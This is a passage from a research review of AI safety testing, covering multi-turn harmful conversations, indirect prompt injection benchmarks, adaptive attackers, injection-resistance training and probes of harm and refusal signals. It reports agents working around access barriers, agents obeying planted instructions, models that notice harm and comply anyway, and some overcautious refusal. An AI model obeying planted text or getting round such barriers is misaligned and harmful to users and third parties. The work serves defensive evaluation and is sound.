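The scores in the first row, 99.3% for single messages and 60% for conversations, use different pass criteria, so the gap between them can't be attributed to conversation alone. A single message passes if the reply doesn't facilitate the harm, whereas a conversation passes only if every reply meets a more detailed set of criteria, which gives the model more chances to fail. A model that handled each turn correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 60% of ten-turn conversations. The criteria also differ by area, so scores of 60% for self-harm and 90%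 for elections don't show that the model is better at elections.

A conversation about self-harm could be inappropriate even if the model never gave someone a method. Anthropic describes a tendency for the model to validate self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. The model also sometimes agreed with a user's fears about seeking help. These remarks appeared in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed the user towards other people, but they could still do damage in a long conversation with someone in distress.

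The margins of error are wide. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, the self-harm figures come from only about 50 conversations. The rates for the last five Claude models without a system prompt range from 54% to 69%, and these differences are too small to show that any of the models is better than the others. Anthropic had already reported some regressions in discussions of suicide and self-harm for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

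The system prompt made a large difference to results on self-harm and child safety, but not on elections. Before launch, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt not to describe self-harm as effective, even when the user does. Developers who build on the model without this prompt don't get the protection, and Anthropic recommends that they add comparable safeguards. The protection may also weaken over a long conversation, as the effect of role descriptions did in the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues.

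Anthropic's policy experts also read the test conversations in each risk area and found two related weaknesses. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In the delivery example, the model would make the first mistake if it looked up every household that had recently moved without asking why the user needed this for a parcel route. It would make the second if it declined to give one woman's address, then provided it when the user offered a new reason. Anthropic writes that these patterns were not pervasive. The card discusses self-harm, child safety and elections separately, so these patterns may not explain the figures in the table.

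Without a system prompt, the model did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about tracking and surveillance, a category that would probably include a search for someone in hiding. It also did worse on biological weapons and violent extremism. In the extremism tests, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist after the user framed the request as an academic or historical exercise.

A new set of tests on influence operations more directly examines harm that is revealed late. It has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which simulated users gradually reveal their deceptive aims. Many of the requests look like routine work, such as sorting posts or fixing code. Partial help towards the harmful result counts as a failure. In one case, the model helped with the legitimate messages for a social-media campaign but declined the work that depended on deception, which was to produce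 a posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

A model can keep refusing a request and still help the user carry it out. In a test on elections, a user asked several times, with different justifications, for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model declined every time, but its refusals described how to construct such a list. A test that only counted refusals would have scored the conversation as a complete success.

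These results describe a model one version behind Anthropic's latest, which *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November. Claude Opus 5, an older model, had a slightly different weakness. Anthropic found that it behaved about as well over several turns as Opus 4.8, but its replies tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also describes evaluations on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the conversation as a whole can. GPT-6 Astra reportedly improves significantly on earlier models in all of them. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so their error rates don't represent ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model also refuses harmless requests less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its gains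 are less likely to come from refusing more of everything.

To test deliberate attacks, OpenAI uses automated attackers that read the model's answers and adjust their strategy over several turns. It reports results by the number of attempts the attacker is allowed, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. Unlike a single success rate, this measure accounts for an attacker's ability to try again. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. This is stronger evidence than success against familiar attacks, although both the model and the attackers came from OpenAI.

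In outside tests, too, attacks succeed more often in conversations than in single messages. In a 2026 comparison by Cisco, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% with conversations, and the rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

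These increases don't settle the dispute about retries, because about five independent attempts would raise a success rate from 2.19% to 11%, and about ten would raise one from 2.74% to nearly 25%. Unless the single requests had a similar number of attempts, the figures can't show how much the conversation itself contributed. Still, a developer who tested only single messages would have judged both models far too favourably.

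If a user's purpose never appears in a session, the model can't recognise it from that session alone. OpenAI has begun to address this outside the model with a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI reports that it has improved how its safeguards handle such information for GPT-6 Astra.

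## Testing agents on dangerous content in tool results

Dangerous content in a tool result can call for opposite responses. For example, a delivery agent should ignore a stranger's planted instruction and finish the route, but should stop if the customer file contains a court order against the user.

Researchers have tested the first case extensively. The newest models rarely obey a planted instruction in standard tests, but an attacker who can practise on the same scenarios still often succeeds. Few tests cover the second case, and the most closely related results are less reassuring.

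### Where each check belongs

The planted instruction and the court order both reach the agent in text returned by a tool, so a check on the opening request can't detect either. The table covers the agent's loop from that point to its final report.

| Step | Planted instruction on a supplier's page | Court order in the customer file |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns text | A filter can flag text that gives the agent orders | The same filter finds nothing, because the order is addressed to the user |
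| The agent interprets the text | It should give the instruction no authority | It should reconsider what the user wants |
| The agent chooses its next call | It should carry on with the route | It should look up nothing more for this user |
| Software runs the call | A filter can block an address on its way to an outsider | The harmful lookup resembles the legitimate ones before it |
| The agent reports back | It should mention the instruction to the dispatcher | It should tell the user that it has stopped |

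Anthropic uses probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In "auto mode", a classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an injection has to get past both. Neither safeguard is likely to prevent the lookup that follows the court order, so the model itself, or a monitor that reads the whole session, has to prevent it.

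The agent also has to distinguish evidence from permission. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that manage computer networks avoid running operations when the only authorisation is in untrusted text. They should avoid it, because anyone could have written that text. The court order is also text in a file, but acting on it means doing less, and stopping by mistake usually does less harm than proceeding by mistake. A stranger could still plant a forged order to halt a company's deliveries, which would make some parcels late. The agent can't authenticate the order, but it can stop and explain why.

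### How injection tests work

Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and two influential benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, followed in 2024. InjecAgent gives an agent an ordinary task and puts hostile text in a tool's output. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that GPT-4 obeyed the hostile text in 24% of the benchmark's 1,054 cases. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that tests of this generation began to separate the user's task from the attacker's goal to measure whether an agent stays useful while it resists.

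AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is a simulated environment in which agents carry out realistic tasks with tools that return untrusted data. Each test pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it completes the task under attack, and how often it achieves the attacker's goal. If an agent pays the bill in 80 of 100 attacked runs and sends the attacker money in 10, its task completion under attack is 80% and the attack success rate is 10%. The two rates needn't add up to 100%, because an agent can do both in the same run, or neither.

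*AutoPI* (2026) writes what the agent reads as

$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$$

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* the outside data, such as tool results. The attacker can only add some text *x* to *d*. A program usually decides whether the attack worked by inspecting the tool calls or the state of the environment, so an agent that merely talks about sending money doesn't count as having sent it.

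Later benchmarks put the hostile text further into the task. *HarnessRisk* (2026) has 128 cases in which the user's task arrives in three messages. The first gives the context, the second introduces or reclassifies material, and the third requests the final operation. Hostile content can therefore appear midway, and the right response may depend on what the agent has already done. The benchmark separately checks whether the agent produced the requested work, whether the unauthorised effect occurred, and whether the agent behaved safely.

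A fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. *AutoPI* notes that most published attack success rates still come from such lists, and that adaptive attackers have repeatedly overturned those results. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) extends AgentDojo to search automatically for better attacks on open models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and also met a test of concealment. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least robust. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked widely on the others. Attacks collected from weak models are a poor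 test of a strong one, because they rarely worked on stronger models.

### Results for current models

The security company Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on it. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical interface. The table gives the estimated percentage chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

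| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 27.0 |

OpenAI reported the results for the two GPT models, and Anthropic reported the rest. The comparison between companies is rough because the two sets of attacks differ slightly (1,810 in OpenAI's and 1,804 in Anthropic's) and because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection-specific safeguards, while the Astra version it tested had safeguards enabled.

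The scores also depend on the age of the attacks. When Opus 5 launched, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. On the later version of the test, which has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the same model's rate is 4.8%.

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. For coding agents, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer models. A second version had longer training on more varied attacks. Each cell below gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models could reason before acting.

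| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31 of 40) | 56.9% (38 of 40) | 12.8% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% (31 of 40) | 86.9% (40 of 40) | 34.1% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27 of 40) | 90.9% (40 of 40) | 18.2% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.5% (36 of 40) | 15.8% (35 of 40) |

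Opus 5 went from 2.7% to 90.9% with no change to the model. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because real attackers can't usually practise on their exact target, and repeated attempts risk detection. That is fair, but it means the low percentages on fixed lists hold only against attackers who can't practise on the target or try repeatedly without that risk.

Most of Fable 5.1's failures in coding came from the older Opus 4.8, which can answer in its place when a classifier detects possible hacking. Against the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them, so nearly nine in ten attacks on Opus 4.8 must have worked. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifier doesn't select requests at random, though, and may have sent the strongest attacks to Opus 4.8. Even so, a safeguard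 against misuse by the user seems to have made the agent easier for a third party to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The kind of environment where a model is most vulnerable depends on the attacker. In Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, at 4.1% after 15 attempts, and almost never failed in coding. With Shade, the order reversed. Only two of 2,800 computer-use attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with more than half of the stronger attacker's coding attempts.

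For web browsing, Anthropic used attacks developed against Opus 4.7 and selected 110 environments in which the agent was certain to encounter them. Without safeguards, 2.6% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and 21 of the 29 successes came after a switch to an older model. With auto mode, none succeeded. Because these attacks could not adapt to auto mode, this result is weaker evidence of robustness than zero successes against Shade would be.

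A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 describes an earlier browser test in which, without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against the more capable Mythos 5 but in only 9 against Sonnet 5. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. In a live contest where expert attackers didn't know which model they faced, 0.19% of attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded, compared with 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

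OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of its internal indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, making failures about 18 times rarer. In another test, an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board with messages encouraging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke failures, so the figures don't estimate behavior in ordinary use.

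### Why one attempt and many give different answers

If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that one attempt works in scenario *i*, the expected share of *S* scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts is

$$\text{ASR}_k = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}(1-p_i)^k$$

With *k* = 1, this is the average of the *p<sub>i</sub>*. As *k* grows, even scenarios with a small *p<sub>i</sub>* eventually count as successes, except those where *p<sub>i</sub>* is close to zero.

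The earlier Shade attacker succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5, and with 200 attempts per scenario it succeeded at least once in 27 of 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally weak, each would have had a more than 99% chance of at least one success. Some scenarios must therefore have been much weaker than average, while 13 withstood all 200 attempts. A developer can learn more from those two groups than from either overall success rate.

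Repeated attempts also test how well a safeguard works against a persistent attacker. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical environment succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, no attempt against the same model succeeded.

An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page gets one attempt at each agent that reads it. But as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, that would compromise one agent on average, which is enough for someone who doesn't care whose data they steal. An attacker who wants a particular person's address has to compromise the one agent that can find it, so the success rate after many attempts on that agent matters more.

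### When in the task the text arrives

Few studies vary the step at which an agent encounters an injection. Rashidi did so using GPT-4o-mini as the agent in 20 scenarios, each designed to take three tool calls. The injected text appeared in the result of one of the first five tool calls. The injection's success rate fell from 60% at the first call to 20% at the second, 10% at the third and zero after that.

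In most runs, the agent finished its task before it reached the later injections. This result therefore has a different cause from the similar-looking finding that models refuse a harmful request more often when it comes late.

| Tool call with the injection | Runs | Agent finished before reaching it | Agent read it and resisted | Agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Second | 20 | 13 | 3 | 4 |
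| Third | 20 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Fourth | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 |

Among the runs that lasted long enough, the agent obeyed 12 of 18 injections at the first call, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 12 at the later ones. Resistance may therefore also have grown with depth, but the samples are very small, and the scenarios in which the agent kept going may differ from those in which it finished early. Rashidi also used the number of steps the agent took to infer whether it had read the injection. In at least one scenario, the agent called the tools out of order and met the "third" injection first.

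Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first tool result would prevent 67% of the successful attacks. The figure is that high because the tasks were short. An agent that opens fifty files would still read 49 of them unprotected, and an attacker would have no reason to target the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the injections at any depth, partly because it made fewer tool calls, so the study provides little evidence about newer models.

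A better experiment would keep the task length fixed and move the injection from the 2nd tool result to the 20th or the 50th, while making sure that the agent always reads it, as Anthropic does in its browser test. This would show whether a long stretch of legitimate work makes an agent more or less likely to follow the injected instructions.

### Training agents to ignore planted instructions

One approach is to teach a model that instructions from some sources outrank others. OpenAI calls this the instruction hierarchy. In the 2024 version, the developer's system message comes first, then the user, and text from tools comes last. The training examples include lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones, which the model should follow, and instructions that conflict with them, which it should ignore. For a conflict, the right reply is the one the model would have given if the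 lower-ranked instruction had been absent. In *AutoPI*'s notation, training on a planted instruction *x* then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P\big(y^{*} \mid s, u, d + x\big)$$

where *y\** is a good reply to the same input without *x*. The loss is small when the model gives that reply even though *x* is there.

The examples without a conflict matter because useful data often contains instructions. A delivery note might ask the driver to ring the side bell, and a model trained only on hostile examples might leave this request out of the route plan.

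Preference training uses the same kind of input with two replies. One, *y*<sup>+</sup>, does the user's task, while the other, *y*<sup>−</sup>, obeys the planted instruction. SecAlign, a method from 2024, trains on pairs like these. A common objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y^{+}\mid C)}{P_0(y^{+}\mid C)} - \log\frac{P(y^{-}\mid C)}{P_0(y^{-}\mid C)}\right]\right)$$

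*C* includes the planted text, *P*<sub>0</sub> is the model before this training, *β* sets how strongly the training pushes, and *σ* is the function 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number *z* into a value between 0 and 1. When training starts, both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of finishing the route and cuts the probability of sending the address to an eighth of what it was, the expression in brackets becomes log 16. With *β* = 1, the loss is then about 0.06. Unlike training on the good reply alone, this method explicitly makes the bad reply less likely.

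Either method works only as well as its examples, so developers now use models to generate the attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini on automatically generated injections that tried to obtain sensitive information, paired with replies in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. It reported that attacks succeeded less often, without a significant loss of performance on normal tasks. The gain was limited against an attack that keeps improving its most promising attempts. SecurityWeek reported that this attack's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% with Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% with Gemini 2.5.

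OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model together with the models it targets. The attacker earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, while the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new weaknesses. On a copy of the arena from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

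After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. It also scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks through browsers and developer tools. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on the same model had a 27.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. Part of that gap comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one, but a model can also become very good at resisting the attacker it trained against and remain weaker against others. For GPT-6 Astra, which had more training of this kind, the Gray Swan figure fell to 8.5%, so the training does help against unfamiliar attacks to some extent.

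Training can also make a model too suspicious. Anthropic staff who tried Sonnet 5 before its release reported that it was oversensitive to suspected injections. But when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals, it found the model's normal abilities unaffected.

In every example of a planted instruction that these methods use, the correct response is to continue the user's task. GPT-Red's defenders earn part of their reward for finishing it. A model trained only on such examples could learn to ignore the court order too. To prepare models for late-revealed harm, the training data also needs cases in which the model should stop the user's task.

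### When a tool result reveals the user's purpose

Few tests cover this case directly. The closest is probably a category in BLIND-ACT, a 2025 benchmark by Shayegani and colleagues for agents that operate computers. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes this category as tasks in which a harmless instruction becomes unsafe only after harmful context appears during the work, often in a file, message or image the agent has to process. That paper examines a related problem, in which the user's instructions are entirely harmless and the danger exists only in the environment.

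*AgentHazard* (2026) places harmful goals inside realistic workflows and judges the agent's actions over the whole run, since the harm may depend on how several steps combine. This matches the case of the user whose delivery plan narrows to one woman better than a single-request test would. But the harmful goal can be spread across the user's own instructions, so a failure doesn't show that the agent misjudged a tool result.

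To score such a run, evaluators must decide which steps were already wrong. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) separates actions that could enable harm later from actions that are harmful in themselves. Looking up someone's public professional profile counts as harmless, but using it to write a fraudulent email does not. Creating an account is harmless unless the purpose is openly deceptive. This distinction doesn't determine whether an address lookup becomes wrong once the agent has read the court order, because only the agent's knowledge has changed. Asif and colleagues' time-based rule handles that case better.

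The tests in the system cards mostly use requests that are harmful from the start. Anthropic gave models 112 malicious computer-use tasks, including surveillance and unauthorised data collection. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, failing to refuse about one in seven. Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, obeyed about one planted instruction in a thousand on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the model seems far better at ignoring planted instructions than at refusing a malicious user. It is unlikely to refuse more often when the harmful intent appears only in the tenth file it opens. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, which would help a user who explains away evidence such as a court order.

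OpenAI tests agents on difficult conversations based on real use, and scores the actions a model takes as well as its final reply. It reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harm in agents' tasks and at avoiding harmful actions.

Another of OpenAI's tests begins just after an agent has run into a barrier, such as a denial of access or a content restriction. The agent should respect the barrier, but GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs. Astra did so in 19%, although it almost never obeys planted instructions. The test shows that agents can read a clear reason to stop in a tool result and keep going. It doesn't measure whether an agent will abandon a harmful task, because the stakes were mostly low and the users weren't malicious.

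A direct test could have the agent open one of four versions of a customer file at the same step. The first contains a court order forbidding the user to contact a customer, the second contains an order naming someone unrelated to the task, the third contains a planted instruction, and the fourth is an ordinary file. The agent should stop only in the first version and finish the task in the other three. Moving the file from the 2nd step to the 40th would then show whether the agent is less likely to stop when it has already done most of the work.

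## Finding out whether the model missed the harm or noticed it and carried on

A delivery agent that opens a customer file, reads the court order in it and then looks up the protected woman's address may have missed what the order meant, or it may have understood and carried on. The log of tool calls looks the same in both cases, but they need different remedies.

If the agent missed the harm, its developer has to improve recognition, perhaps by training it on harm buried deep in long inputs or by ensuring that summaries keep the earlier messages needed to understand later ones. If the agent noticed the harm and carried on, the developer has to make it more likely to stop when it recognises harm, or add a monitor that reads the internal signal and halts the agent, because more practice at recognising harmful files would help little.

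The easiest way to find out whether the model missed the harm or noticed it is to pause the run after the file arrives and ask the model whether continuing could hurt someone. A "no" suggests that it missed the harm, but a "yes" is harder to interpret because the question itself prompts the model to look for harm. Written reasoning can also help. Kasu and colleagues found models that identified a violation in their reasoning and then committed it, so those models had clearly noticed. But reasoning that doesn't mention the harm is only weak evidence that the model missed it, since a model may not write down everything it notices.

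### Building a probe

A probe looks for the information inside the model instead of asking for it. Each layer of a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation (4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B). To build a probe for harm, a researcher runs the model on many harmful and harmless inputs, records the activation *h* at a chosen layer and token, and fits a classifier that separates the two groups. A linear probe computes

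$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and *σ* turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. A simpler method takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Researchers call *v* a direction. How far a new activation extends along it gives a harm reading for that input.

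The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The new inputs should come from a different source, because a probe can learn patterns specific to one dataset instead of learning to detect harm. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on the small model Gemma-3-4b-it was 99.6% accurate on data similar to its training data, but identified only 29.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. For late-revealed harm, the harmless twins described earlier would make good test inputs. They have the same history and length as the harmful versions, so a probe can't use either to tell them apart.

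Long inputs can also make a signal look absent when it is there. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations from short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests among whole code repositories. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones.

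Averaging token scores can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the 50 tokens of the request each score 10 and every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a 100-token prompt but −0.99 in a 100,000-token prompt, almost the same as for harmless text. Probes that looked for the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text missed only about 2% to 5% of the long attacks in the better designs. They read the same model as the averaging probe, so the signal was present in the model and averaging had lost it. Taking the maximum can cause more false alarms, however, because a longer text offers more chances for one. One such probe flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts, although the design that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged only 1.2%.

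A probe that works on new inputs shows that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether that information affects behaviour, the researcher has to change it and see what the model does. One way, called steering, is to add some of the direction *v* to the activations for a harmless request. Another is to copy part of the activations from one input into the model's run on another.

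### Harm and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used steering to show that recognising harm and refusing are separate inside a model. In versions of Llama and Qwen, they found that activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

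To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different causal effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same steering makes a model refuse when given only the request. A model can therefore refuse a request it represents as harmless or help with one it represents as harmful.

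The causal result may not hold for every model. In Reblitz-Richardson (2026), *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steering along a harm direction reversed a third of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. It also seemed to reverse 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, but that effect disappeared in a stricter test that compared it with equally strong steering in random directions.

Jailbreaks can make a model miss the harm or carry on despite noticing it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) suggested that some work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under three kinds of successful jailbreak. When the attacker gave the model a persona to play, the harm signal stayed high and the refusal signal fell, so the model had noticed the harm. When the attacker disguised the request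 as code, both signals fell to about the level of a harmless prompt, so the model had apparently missed it.

The remaining kind of jailbreak reworded the request. The harm signal fell and the refusal signal rose, but the model still complied. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that jailbreaks succeed by keeping the refusal signal low, and it shows that a model can comply despite a high reading on a refusal probe.

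Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal returned once the model began to write its harmful answer. The signal returned strongly for the persona and reworded prompts and more weakly for the code. This could partly reflect the harmful words now in the text rather than a new judgement of the request. When an attack hides the harm from the model at first, the returning signal may still give the model a second chance to stop, if training can teach it to refuse mid-reply.

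*SafeDepth* found that probes sometimes detected danger in prompts that the model then answered harmfully. Halfway through the model's 32 layers, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. The researchers then changed whether the model ran or skipped a single later layer while it read the prompt. In six cases a refusal became harmful help, and in one case harmful help became a refusal. Later layers can therefore reverse the outcome after a probe can detect the harm, but a single layer rarely decides the outcome, since 170 other refusals remained refusals after the same kind of change.

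A further experiment copied one activation from a request to exploit security flaws into a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing them. The model began with "I am not capable of providing tutorials", then outlined the repairs. The copied activation had added a tendency to refuse without changing which task the model responded to. This is only one example, and it comes from a version of Llama-3-8B altered to skip layers. A model that always runs every layer may behave differently.

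### What changes when tools are available

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, give the clearest evidence that models can notice harm and carry on. They put harmful requests from AgentHarm to eight open models, first as ordinary chat and then with more and more of an agent's setup added. In one condition, the model could see the relevant tools but was told to reply in prose. In the last, it was told to use them. The table shows how often the models refused, and how well a probe separated harmful from harmless requests in chat and in the last condition.

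| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Refused, tools visible (%) | Refused, told to use tools (%) | Probe AUROC, chat | Probe AUROC, told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
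| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing nearly everything to refusing about one request in ten, while the probe lost little accuracy. Telling a model that it was an agent, without showing it any tools, had no consistent effect. Showing it the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop in refusals, even though the model had instructions to answer in prose.

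Rodríguez and colleagues then compared how often models refused requests with the same harm reading in chat and with tools. In chat, the models refused most requests whether the reading was high or low. With tools, they refused few requests until the reading passed a certain point, after which refusals rose steeply. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An agent with an address-lookup tool might therefore register the same harm as a chatbot and still look up the address, because it needs a stronger signal before it refuses.

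This comparison assumes that equal readings mean equal recognition in chat and in tool use. That may be only roughly true, because the harm directions in the two settings differ. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.22 to 0.71. The scoring also differed, since a judge model assessed the chat replies, while software checked for the harmful tool calls in the conditions with tools. Neither problem seems large enough to explain Llama-3.1-8B's fall from 94% to 10%, but both make the exact threshold less certain.

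In all these tests, the user's request was harmful from the start, so they don't show what a model detects when the harm first appears in a file. If anything, they suggest that agents would have trouble acting on harm that appears this way, because the tools are already available when the file arrives and a hint in a file will often be weaker than an open request.

### Conversations

The evidence on multi-turn conversations is harder to reconcile. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied five successful Crescendo conversations with Llama-3-8B and a version of it hardened against jailbreaks. They trained probes on single requests and replies, reached over 99% accuracy on these, and then applied the probes to the harmful final reply of each conversation. They varied only how much of the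 conversation came before that reply.

As they restored more of the earlier turns, the probes classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the probes classified many more as harmful. Presenting the conversation as a single user message made almost no difference, so the effect came from the conversation's content rather than from the model having written half of it. The model seems to miss the harm because each step looks ordinary.

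The probe, rather than the model, might be missing the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to some other difference between single requests and long conversations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) supports that doubt, finding that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate in later turns, especially along a direction derived from the final turns of multi-turn attacks. They were easiest to separate when the full history was included. Information about the harm may therefore be present in a form that a probe trained on single requests doesn't detect. However, a direction derived from attacks could partly reflect their style or the more explicit wording of their last messages.

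Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a different kind of detector. GradSafe, designed for single prompts, pairs a prompt *x* with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. It compares this with the average gradient for known harmful prompts:

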